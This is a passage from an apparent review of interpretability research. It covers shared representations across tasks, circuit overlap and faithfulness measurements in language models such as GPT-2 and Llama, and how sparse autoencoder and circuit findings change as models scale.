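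Sharing can also stop a network from learning a task properly. Yang and colleagues had to train networks on the two decision tasks with identical stimuli five times as often as on the others. Otherwise, the networks got stuck ignoring the cue and combining both modalities, which gave the right answer about 75% of the time on both tasks.

### Learning quickly or doing two things at once

In the work of Yang and Driscoll, a cue selects one task at a time, so tasks can share representations with little harm to performance. Sharing can do more harm when a network has to perform two tasks at once. *Geometry of Shared Representations* (Henselman-Petrusek, Segert and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a coloured word, such as "green" printed in red. A person can respond to the colour or the word, either by speaking or by pointing, which makes four tasks.

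A network could have one unit each for colour, word, speech and pointing, with the colour and word units both connected to the speech and pointing units. If we list the units' activations in that order, saying the colour is (1, 0, 1, 0) and pointing according to the word is (0, 1, 0, 1). Doing both activates all four units. But saying the word while pointing according to the colour also activates all four, so the activations don't determine which input should go to which output.

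Giving each task its own units removes the ambiguity. If speech and pointing use different colour units and different word units, the two combinations activate different units. But the network then has to learn about colours twice, whereas with shared units, every example that involves a colour improves both colour tasks.

Henselman-Petrusek and colleagues trained some networks on single tasks and others on several tasks at once, and developed a geometric measure of how much their representations overlapped. When they alternated between the two kinds of training in the same network, the measure and the error on simultaneous tasks rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.96. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* found the same trade-off in deep networks, where sharing representations sped up learning but made simultaneous performance worse.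 It also notes that trained networks, unlike brains, can avoid the trade-off by running as several copies.

In *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, Musslick, Saxe and colleagues use this trade-off to explain why people can do so few demanding things at once. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) shows that, over a wide range of conditions, a learner that maximizes its expected reward gives up the ability to do both tasks at once to learn faster. Shared representations can therefore be the better choice even when there is enough room for separate ones.

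A network can produce several outputs without this conflict. Xu's networks computed a sum and a product at the same time with a shared body, and both outputs needed the same pair of numbers. In the colour and word tasks, however, different inputs have to reach different outputs, and the shared units don't record which input goes to which output.

### Faces and objects

Tasks can also separate when a network doesn't have to do them at once. Dobs, Martinez-Trujillo and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained image-processing networks to recognize faces, objects or both. Networks trained on only one of these tasks did poorly on the other, so the two tasks favour different features. *A tale of two lexica* reports a similar result for networks that process words.

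Networks trained on both tasks did well at both and developed largely separate systems for them without being built to do so. The separation was incomplete. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages remained general, and only the final stages were specific to faces. An interpreter could therefore judge the tasks to be entangled or separate depending on which layer they examined.

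The choice of tasks mattered here too. According to an abstract for a talk about this work, listed on World Wide, networks separated less when they learned objects together with food or cars. A plausible reason is that telling cars apart depends on features also useful for other objects, while telling faces apart depends on subtle differences that matter little elsewhere. The abstract doesn't test this.

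### Why scarcity can separate tasks or make them overlap

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, studied separation in a network with two built-in modules. Neurons were connected densely within each module and sparsely between modules. The input was a pair of handwritten digits. Which digit the network had to output depended on whether the two were both odd or both even, or one of each. In an ideal division of labour, each module recognizes one digit and sends the other module only whether that digit is odd or even.

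The researchers tested whether each module had specialized by trying to read both digits from its activity, by ablating it, and by checking how its activity varied with each digit. In the main experiment, each module had 25 neurons and received only its own digit. With only about 70 of the 625 possible connections between modules in each direction, the network was highly modular by a standard index, but the modules specialized only weakly. Specialization rose sharply when almost no connections were left.

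When both modules received both digits, the number of neurons mattered more. The modules specialized when each was too small to recognize both digits on its own. They did not specialize if the two digits were usually the same, because one digit then nearly determined the other, and they specialized more when they had to recognize letters from two different sets.

Scarcity therefore made these modules specialize, whereas in the superposition account it makes features overlap. The two results concern different degrees of scarcity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recognizing a digit without overlap takes 20 neurons and that both modules receive both digits.

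- With 50 neurons, each module has room to recognize both digits. The work can be duplicated, and nothing forces the modules to specialize.
- With 25 neurons, each module has room for one digit, so the best solution is to divide the work.
- With 10 neurons, the two modules together have room for only one digit. The network has to let features overlap or make more mistakes.

Béna and Goodman's result applies when a network shrinks from 50 neurons to 25 and the shortage of neurons removes duplicates. The superposition account applies when the network shrinks further, from 25 to 10, and no longer has room for even one copy of everything. If this is right, specialization should first rise and then fall as a network gets smaller or its tasks increase in number. Nobody seems to have tested this in a single experiment.

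The inputs also differ. Both digits are present in every example, so features for one would constantly interfere with features for the other, much more than if the tasks ran at different times. Specialization in Béna and Goodman's sense is a property of whole modules, so a module that handles only one digit could still contain many polysemantic neurons.

Driscoll's large networks show that ample capacity doesn't necessarily lead to duplication either. Their tasks shared steps and ran one at a time, so one copy of each step was enough, and the process that Turner and Barak describe is unlikely to produce a second.

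### Comparison with monkeys

In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) looked for similar sharing in the brains of two monkeys. The monkeys learned three tasks in which they judged a picture's shape or colour and responded by looking towards one of two targets. In the first task they judged shape and used one pair of targets, in the second they judged colour and used a different pair, and in the third they judged colour and used the first pair. The third task could therefore reuse the colour judgment from the second and the responses from the first.

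The researchers trained a classifier to read the colour category from neural activity during one colour task and tested it on the other. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in flexible behaviour, the classifier worked whichever of the two tasks it was trained on. A classifier for the response also transferred between the two tasks that used the same targets. During the third task, the colour signal appeared before the response signal and predicted it from trial to trial. Individual neurons had mixed responses throughout, so what the tasks shared was visible in directions of activity, as in the tanh networks.

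In three other areas, colour signals transferred between tasks only weakly and late. In the striatum, they did not transfer significantly, even though a classifier trained and tested on the same task could read the colour. Response signals transferred in every area. The recordings show that two tasks represent colour in the same format, but without ablations they can't show whether both tasks would fail if that representation were damaged.

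## Measurements of circuit overlap in language models

Nobody has a list of the tasks a language model has learned, so researchers pick a few tasks it can do, extract a circuit for each, and measure how much the circuits overlap.

### A circuit that two tasks share

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the beach, and Tom gave a towel to". The right answer, "Anna", is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. In 2022, Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 Small does this with its attention heads. Some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. Inhibition heads use that signal to steer mover heads away from "Tom", so the mover heads attend to "Anna" and copy it to the output.

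If every task had its own circuit, a full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself, as Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) point out in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They found the same circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium and then gave that model a different task. It read a list of three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil and a black necklace, and had to name the colour of one.

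To find the attention heads that affected the answer, they ran the model on two prompts that differed in one detail, such as which object the question was about. They copied a head's output from one run into the other and checked whether the answer changed. They then traced back to the heads that fed into those.

The indirect-object and colour tasks relied on largely the same heads to detect a repeated word and to copy the answer. In the middle step, the indirect-object task used inhibition heads, which steer the mover heads' attention away from certain words, while the colour task used three other heads that steer it towards certain words. Of the 32 heads that were important for at least one task, 25 were important for both, an overlap of 78%. The circuit for a less similar task, choosing a year later than a given one, had 18 parts, of which only three also belonged to the indirect-object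 circuit and four to the colour circuit.

GPT-2 Medium's answer was always one of the three listed colours, but it was correct only 49.6% of the time. The model's three inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit.

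The researchers had to know the right answer to make this repair, so it is not a practical way to improve the model. But it shows that researchers can use an explanation of one task to predict how to change the model's behaviour on another, which is stronger evidence of shared machinery than a count of common heads. The count also depends on the model. In GPT-2 XL, the tasks shared none of their ten most important heads, though several of those heads had similar roles.

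### How to extract and compare circuits

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so later studies score all of a model's parts automatically. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) explain the usual procedure in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* The procedure treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers of neurons that process each position in the text separately). An edge connects each node to every later node that can receive its output.

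Each example pairs a clean input with a corrupted one that calls for a different answer. For instance, the clean input "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", and the corrupted input "The key on the cabinet" with "is". A metric m, such as the probability of a plural verb minus that of a singular one, measures how well the model does. The effect of an edge is the change in m when the edge's signal on the corrupted input replaces its signal on the clean one.

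Testing every edge separately would take too many runs. The standard shortcut estimates the effects of all the edges at once by multiplying the change in each edge's signal by the gradient of m, the rate at which m changes with that signal. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs makes the estimate more reliable.

The researchers then rank the edges and keep the top ones as the circuit. To test it, they run the model on the clean input but give every edge outside the circuit its corrupted signal. The circuit's faithfulness is

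F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

where m_C is the score with only the circuit intact, m is the whole model's score, and m_∅ is the score when everything is corrupted. If m is 0.8, m_∅ is −0.8 and m_C is 0.56, then F is 1.36/1.6, or 0.85. Hanna and colleagues kept adding edges until F reached this level.

The simplest way to compare two circuits is by their overlap, again measured with the Jaccard index. The overlap expected by chance increases with circuit size. For two random circuits that each contain a fraction p of a model's parts, it is about p/(2 − p), which is 0.01 for circuits of 2% and 0.14 for circuits of 25%. Another measure, cross-task faithfulness, is the value of F when one task's circuit is run on another task's inputs.

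Hanna and colleagues compared ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as making verbs agree, and five concerned its use, such as recalling a capital city. The average circuit contained about 0.7% to 3% of the edges, depending on the task. The median overlap between tasks was 0.11, which is low but well above chance. Overlap was highest, at 0.43, between naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to. Identifying indirect objects, naming colours and keeping track of what is in which box overlapped by 0.27 on average. That is far below the 78% that Merullo and colleagues found for two of these tasks, but they studied a different model and counted heads instead of edges.

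Clustering the tasks by cross-task faithfulness, unlike clustering them by overlap, put all five tasks about form in a group of their own. But even within a group, one task's circuit typically recovered only 11% to 14% of the model's performance on another task.

The two measures disagree partly because overlap counts every edge equally. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026), circuits with little overlap could sometimes still perform each other's tasks. The researchers suggest that a few shared edges account for much of the circuits' performance, in which case low overlap isn't good evidence that two tasks are independent.

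### Whole blocks or single neurons

Li and Subramani show how much the measured overlap between circuits depends on the size of their parts. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects and school science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. They used attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts in one analysis and single MLP neurons in another. The models had between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks but more than 229,000 neurons.

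They measured whether a task's circuit was consistent across examples and specific to that task. Consistency is the share of each example's circuit made up of parts that appear in the circuits for at least half of the task's examples. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed than when another task's is. The table gives results for both extraction methods, the gradient shortcut and an alternative called relevance patching.

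| | Heads and blocks, gradient | Heads and blocks, relevance | Neurons, gradient | Neurons, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median consistency | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

When circuits were made of heads and blocks, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. When circuits were made of neurons, removing the task's own circuit hurt far more than removing another task's, but few of the neurons that mattered for one example mattered for most others. Removing the few that did recur still usually did much more damage than removing random neurons. The exceptions were Boolean logic, where the extra damage was small, and the indirect-object task, where accuracy did not change.

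The unit of analysis can produce this contrast by itself. Suppose an MLP block has 8,000 neurons, and addition uses 100 of them while translation uses a different 100. Researchers who remove the whole block will break both tasks and find that they overlap completely, while those who remove individual neurons will find no overlap.

Circuits in small models are especially likely to overlap because there are few parts to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads, so a circuit with 10% of these parts has 23. In both Gemma models, more than 90% of the parts that the gradient method selected for each circuit were MLP blocks. If all 23 parts were MLP blocks, any two circuits would share at least 20 of the 26 blocks, an overlap of at least 0.77 even if the tasks had nothing in common. Removing either circuit would also disable most of the model's MLP blocks, which would probably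 ruin performance on almost any task. Some of the apparent entanglement therefore comes from the small number of parts and the extraction method's tendency to select MLP blocks.

Li and Subramani also removed only the heads and blocks that appeared in one task's circuit and not in another's. For most tasks, removing these components harmed other tasks at least as much as the intended one. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25% on average.

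Analyzing smaller parts did not produce circuits that were both consistent and specific. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers repeated the analysis with the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders, each of which is supposed to correspond to a single feature. The resulting circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because it comes from one model and because sparse autoencoders have their own flaws.

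Specificity also has more than one definition. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) removes one circuit and subtracts the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. Suppose removing addition's circuit lowers the scores on both addition and translation by 60 points, while removing translation's circuit lowers the addition score by 10. Addition's circuit looks very specific by Li and Subramani's definition, with a gap of 50 points (60 minus 10). It scores zero by the definition in *Slaying the Hydra*, which is the one needed to remove a single ability safely, because removing the circuit damages translation as much as addition.

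### Two tasks in one circuit

These comparisons start from a list of tasks that researchers drew up. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tests what happens when that list is wrong. The team mixed equal numbers of examples from two tasks and extracted a single circuit, as if the mixture were one task.

One mixture combined addition with a task in which the model reads what each box contains and then has to name the contents of one box. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with each circuit limited to 5% of the edges.

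| Circuit extracted from | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit could perform the other task, so the model seems to handle the two tasks differently. Yet the mixture produced a single circuit that performed both tasks at least as well as the separate circuits did. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains a single mechanism.

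The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. All three circuits were the same size, so the mixed one contained only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it was as faithful on addition as the addition circuit itself. More than half of the addition circuit's edges were therefore unnecessary for its score. Overlap figures include such edges, which is another reason not to take the figures literally.

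### Several circuits in one task

Rai and colleagues also looked for the opposite mistake, in which one name covers several mechanisms. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the complexity, sentence structure or subject matter while keeping the rule for the right answer. They extracted a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as carrying over if it did as well as the other variant's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise. The table shows the number of pairs of variants in three models.

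| Task | Carried over both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits carried over in both directions in only 43 of the 136 pairs (32%). The box task supplied 101 of those pairs, so the total mostly reflects that task. In the other three tasks, circuits carried over in both directions in 15 of 35 pairs (43%).

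The 86 pairs that carried over in only one direction are hard to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other. For example, a circuit extracted from sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but a circuit extracted from sums of two did not work on sums of three. The seven pairs that did not carry over in either direction are better evidence of separate mechanisms, and all of them came from the indirect-object and box tasks.

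Other studies also suggest that identifying indirect objects is more than one task. The correct next word is "Anna" in both "Anna and Tom went to the beach, and Tom gave a towel to" and "Tom and Anna went to the beach, and Tom gave a towel to", but that name comes first in one prompt and second in the other. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for every prompt and finds that the circuits cluster by this order. When the answer comes second, several heads mark it as the second item in a pair, a clue that isn't available when it comes first.

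Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits by penalizing edges that earlier searches had used. Two of the circuits they found for identifying indirect objects were 100% accurate, but their overlap was only 4.1%, about twice what chance would give. The circuits from twenty such searches had only 11 edges in common.

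Those 11 edges, however, reached over 90% accuracy by themselves, and three of them alone reached 86.7%. When the researchers prohibited these three edges, they could not find a good circuit for the task as a whole, but they did find one for each of the two word orders when they treated them as separate tasks.

Circuits with different edges can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had models continue a sequence of words by copying from an earlier occurrence, and varied only how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits for rare and common words contained different edges, but so did circuits extracted repeatedly from the same group of words. A circuit extracted from one group also generally worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model, the edges that most groups shared recovered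 at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to use one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different parts for each rule. In these six, the circuits had different edges and also failed to transfer. So a circuit's failure on another set of examples is better evidence of separate mechanisms than low overlap is. That makes the transfer results of Rai and colleagues more convincing than a comparison of edges alone.

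The way researchers test a circuit can also hide differences. Some studies keep all the outgoing connections of every selected part, not only the selected connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Counting tasks from the inside

If one named task can involve several mechanisms, and two tasks can share a mechanism, the number of tasks a model has learned depends on how tasks are defined. The 32 variants that Rai and colleagues used could count as four tasks, 32 tasks, or some number in between.

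Kisako and colleagues give examples of both kinds of mismatch. In the five models they studied, circuits for calculating 2 × 1 + 3 were similar whether the prompt used digits or words, but the models used a different circuit when asked to spell out the expression instead of calculating it. The circuit for deciding which operation comes first was largely separate from the circuit for calculating, although a person would treat that decision as a step in the calculation. Neither circuit could fully perform the other's task. The researchers suspect that the models don't calculate step by step as people do.

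Sometimes there is no clear boundary between tasks. In the box task, Rai and colleagues varied the position of the object asked about, from first to eighth in the list. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, but those for the first and eighth positions overlapped by 0.41. The circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about the first object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Because the circuits changed gradually across positions, any division of the eight positions into separate tasks would be somewhat arbitrary.

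The same researchers tried grouping examples by the model's computation. They recorded which edges mattered for each example, clustered examples with similar records, and extracted one circuit per cluster. When they mixed indirect-object and sequence examples in GPT-2, the method produced seven clusters, none of which contained examples of both tasks. It also largely separated the seven pairs of variants in which neither variant's circuit had worked on the other. For the other pairs, its circuits were not consistently better separated than circuits from random groups.

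This method can't yet count a model's tasks. For variants of one task, the researchers set the number of clusters themselves because the automatic rule made too many. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts the parts of two small language models into those used in all tasks, in one family of tasks or in a single task, but the researchers decide in advance which tasks form a family.

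Any attempt to relate task count to interpretability in language models depends on how researchers define a task. In the experiments with logic gates and modular arithmetic, the number of required outputs fixed the number of tasks. For a language model, two researchers could have identical measurements, yet one might report two entangled tasks and the other a single task with a single mechanism.

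### What finished models cannot show

These studies all compared a few tasks within models that had already learned many, rather than training otherwise similar models on different numbers of tasks. High overlap among six tasks may mean that the six are closely related or that the parts are large, but it doesn't show that learning more tasks increased the overlap.

Following one model through training comes a little closer to testing the effect of the number of tasks, since the model gains abilities as it learns. Li and Subramani did this with OLMo-2-1B and found that its circuits were most consistent within the first 32 billion tokens of training, after which consistency declined. But many other things change during training, and Li and Subramani measured consistency across examples of the same task, not overlap between tasks.

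Circuits can also overlap because some parts are useful for many tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for the six tasks shared 17 parts: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to whichever words mattered for the current task. In the two models that Zhang and colleagues studied, most tasks used the early attention heads, while later layers contained narrower circuits. Dobs and colleagues found much the same arrangement in networks that recognize faces and objects.

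Li and Subramani point out that such reuse might help a model generalize by letting it apply the same operation in many contexts. They also warn that two tasks can share a part without sharing an algorithm, because every task may need that part.

The repair by Merullo and colleagues is so far the clearest evidence that two language tasks share a working mechanism, because they predicted how later heads would respond to it. Most overlap studies include no such test. Removing an MLP block might break two tasks because both need the same operation, or because the block contains unrelated features for each. One explanation would cover both tasks if they share an operation, but if the features are unrelated, an interpreter would have to separate them and explain each task individually.

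## Scaling studies: what changes as models grow in size, data and breadth

Larger language models can generally do more tasks, but they usually also have more neurons and more training data, so comparing models of different sizes does not isolate the effect of task count. Size and task count can even have opposite effects. In the experiments with logic gates, the number of rival explanations per gate fell as networks learned more gates and rose steeply as networks became wider.

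### How growth in size can hide growth in tasks

Suppose a layer with m dimensions represents n features, each with a direction of length one, and n is larger than m. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known geometric limit on how far apart such directions can be. In any arrangement, at least one pair of directions has a squared overlap of at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

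In the most even arrangement, every pair overlaps by this amount. Each feature then overlaps with the n − 1 others, so its total squared overlap is n/m − 1, which depends only on the number of features per dimension. The table applies these formulas to invented numbers.

| | Dimensions | Features | Total squared overlap per feature | Squared overlap of one pair, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
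| Starting model | 1,000 | 4,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| More features | 1,000 | 8,000 | 7 | 0.88 |
| More dimensions | 2,000 | 4,000 | 1 | 0.25 |
| More of both | 2,000 | 8,000 | 3 | 0.38 |

Doubling the features alone raises the total overlap from 3 to 7, and doubling the dimensions alone lowers it from 3 to 1. Doubling both leaves it at 3, so someone who compared only the first and last rows could wrongly conclude that extra features make no difference.

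The changes don't cancel in other measures. The squared overlap between any two features is half as large in the last row as in the first, so an input that activates the same number of features causes about half as much squared error in each readout. But an interpreter has twice as many features to explain.

Whether real models resemble the last row depends on how fast the number of features grows with model size. Liu and colleagues calculate that in Chinchilla, a family of language models from DeepMind, the number of parameters grew roughly as the width to the power 2.5, so a model with ten times as many parameters was only about 2.5 times as wide. If the number of features grew in proportion to the number of parameters, each layer of the larger model would have about four times as many features per unit of width, but nobody knows how fast the number of features grows.

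The number of features per dimension depends on the counting method. Shi and colleagues count only the features that a given type of readout can recover to within a set error, so the same layer can have different ratios for different types of readout.

### Wider networks with a fixed number of features

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of width in a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model, which compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recovers it. They varied the number of dimensions and kept the number of features fixed, at 1,000 or 10,240 depending on the experiment. Some features were much more common than others, as some words are in text.

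They controlled the amount of superposition by changing the weight decay. With ordinary weight decay, the network represented the most common features and dropped the rest. With a reversed version, which pushed every feature's vector towards length one, the network represented nearly all the features, with some overlap. Networks with the same number of features and dimensions could therefore have weak or strong superposition.

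Width also affected the two kinds of network differently. When superposition was weak, almost all the error came from dropped features, so the benefit of adding dimensions depended on how common the next features to be represented were. When superposition was strong, the error came from interference. This error was inversely proportional to the number of dimensions for a wide range of feature frequencies, and roughly proportional to the number of features active at once.

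The researchers then looked for the same pattern in four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns the model's final activations into predictions. The average squared overlap between these directions was roughly inversely proportional to the model's width. The part of the loss that depended on model size was inversely proportional to the width raised to the power 0.91, close to the toy model's prediction of an exponent of 1.

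This is good evidence that superposition persists in large models and that width reduces the interference it causes. But a token list stays the same length however much a model learns, so the calculation covers only the third row of the table, where dimensions increase and features do not. It doesn't show how many abstract features the middle layers of a larger model represent.

Liu and colleagues suggest that model builders should encourage superposition, because in their toy networks it gave lower loss at the same width. However, a network that drops rare features instead leaves an interpreter fewer features to explain.

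### A fixed list of concepts in models built to be interpretable

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, also kept a list fixed while their models grew. Like weight-sparse transformers, in which training sets most connections to zero, their models have interpretability built in. Just before the output, a "concept module" rewrites the model's activations as the sum of three parts:

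- known concepts, from a library of more than 33,000 that have human-readable labels
- further concepts that the model discovers during training
- a remainder that neither set of concepts captures

They trained models that predict the next token and models that fill in hidden tokens, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They scored each model on how accurately it detected the known concepts, how independent the known part was of the discovered part, how much of each prediction came from concepts rather than the remainder, and how well the tokens each concept favoured matched its label. All four scores improved with scale. Detection and independence improved mainly with the number of parameters, while the match with labels improved mainly with the amount of training text.

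Guide Labs, the company behind this research, presents the result as contrary to the usual expectation that larger models are harder to interpret. Its post, *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), suggests that larger representations may have more room for the concepts. If so, the result is consistent with the crowding argument, which predicts that a fixed list of features becomes easier to separate as dimensions increase. Testing whether breadth makes models harder to interpret would require lengthening the list.

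The scores also measure less than their names suggest. The independence score compares the sum of all the known concepts with the sum of all the discovered ones, so it doesn't show that a model separates known concepts from each other, such as tax law from accounting. The share of each prediction that comes from concepts includes the discovered concepts. There are three times as many of these as known concepts, and they have no labels until someone interprets them.

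The improvement may look larger than it is because of the smallest models. The concept library is the same size at every scale, so the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in an 8-billion-parameter one. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest models use their parameters poorly, which raises their loss. This inefficiency could also have lowered their interpretability scores.

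The team used its smaller models to predict the scores of Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The predictions for three of the scores were fairly accurate, but those for independence were not. Steerling-8B scored 1.55 on this measure, where lower is better. That was better than the 2.16 predicted by a formula based on total computing power, but much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a formula that treated parameters and training text separately. The second formula had fitted the smaller models considerably better, yet the company's post mentions only the favourable comparison.

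Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in the result, because it is a startup that develops models of this kind. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* reports that it raised $9 million in seed funding. Ordinary language models have no concept module, so nobody can calculate these scores for them, and the trend may not hold for those models.

### How many dictionary entries a larger model needs

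Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured how large a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has to be to reconstruct a layer's activations in models of different sizes. The models shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, and the autoencoders were allowed 32 active dictionary entries per token. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and enlarging the dictionary reduced the error less than it did in smaller models.

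Researchers built a dictionary with 16 million entries for GPT-4. When they replaced one layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power. The dictionary had therefore missed a lot of the information that GPT-4 uses.

Larger models may have higher error because they can do more and therefore have more features. Gao and colleagues expected GPT-4's broad abilities to require a great many. But larger models also have more dimensions to reconstruct and may have more features active at once. With the limit fixed at 32 entries, either of these could raise the error even if the total number of features stayed the same.

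The number of entries in a dictionary is also a poor measure of the number of features, as Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) explain in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. If every feature is either present or absent, the best dictionary has one entry for each of the most common features, and enlarging it adds rarer ones. But some features vary continuously, like a direction on a circle. A dictionary can cover the circle with four entries, or with dozens that each respond to a narrower arc and together reconstruct the circle slightly better.

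Training may therefore spend new entries on finer divisions of a common feature instead of on rare features that the dictionary still lacks. Michaud and colleagues model this with two exponents. The frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i to the power −(1 + α), and the error on a continuous feature falls as the number of entries devoted to it to the power −β. If β is smaller than α and all the features are continuous, a dictionary with N entries finds a number of features proportional to

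N^((1 + β)/(1 + α))

For example, if α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, a dictionary with ten times as many entries finds only about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features because a single continuous feature took up so many of the entries.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in language models. When they trained sparse autoencoders on artificial features that varied in strength as well as direction, extra dictionary entries soon stopped helping, so the problem would be mild if real features vary in the same way. Until someone settles this, a larger dictionary could mean either that a model has more features or only that the dictionary divides the same features more finely.

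In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) tested whether a larger dictionary makes it easier to remove one piece of knowledge without damaging others. They taught four models facts about fictional authors. For each of 19 authors, they then suppressed the dictionary entries that responded more to that author than to the others. They defined selectivity as the increase in loss on the target author divided by the increase on the authors the model was supposed to remember. They also measured the overlap between the entries active for the target author and those active for the authors to be remembered. The table shows how these measures changed as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 entries to 64,000.

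| Model | Parameters | Selectivity | Overlap of active entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 2.34 → 2.03 | 0.960 → 0.964 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 2.55 → 3.48 | 0.902 → 0.805 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 1.08 → 5.52 | 0.902 → 0.801 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 3.08 → 6.06 | 0.944 → 0.331 |

With the largest dictionaries, the two largest models were the easiest to edit selectively. The smallest model gained nothing from a larger dictionary. Hatua and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries help only if a model already represents the two groups separately.

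The overlap figures only partly support this. Overlap fell by almost the same amount in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, but selectivity rose by a third in one and fivefold in the other. Four models of at most a billion parameters are also too few to establish a trend with size. Still, the experiment shows that needing a larger dictionary doesn't necessarily make a model's knowledge harder to separate. With the smallest dictionary, GPT-2 Large was the hardest of the four to edit selectively, but with the largest it was the second easiest.

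High scores for a dictionary can also mislead. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests even when their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

### Units and circuits in larger models

A larger network might be able to give more of its features their own neuron. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by asking people to predict how individual units would respond. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new images would activate it more, so guessing would give a score of 50%.

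The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine image-processing networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. People scored about 80% on every network, and slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. More accurate networks were no easier for people to predict.

These scores describe only the units' most extreme responses. When the researchers tested two of the networks with images that activated the units a little less strongly, people's scores dropped sharply. The test also can't distinguish a monosemantic unit from a polysemantic one whose example images show all its meanings. And it covers only single units, so it would miss features that had become easier to interpret along other directions.

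The evidence from circuits is more encouraging. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) extracted circuits for four simple tasks, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, from Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models all learned from the same text. For the task of identifying indirect objects, they worked out the method that the 160-million-parameter model used and measured how much larger models depended on each step.

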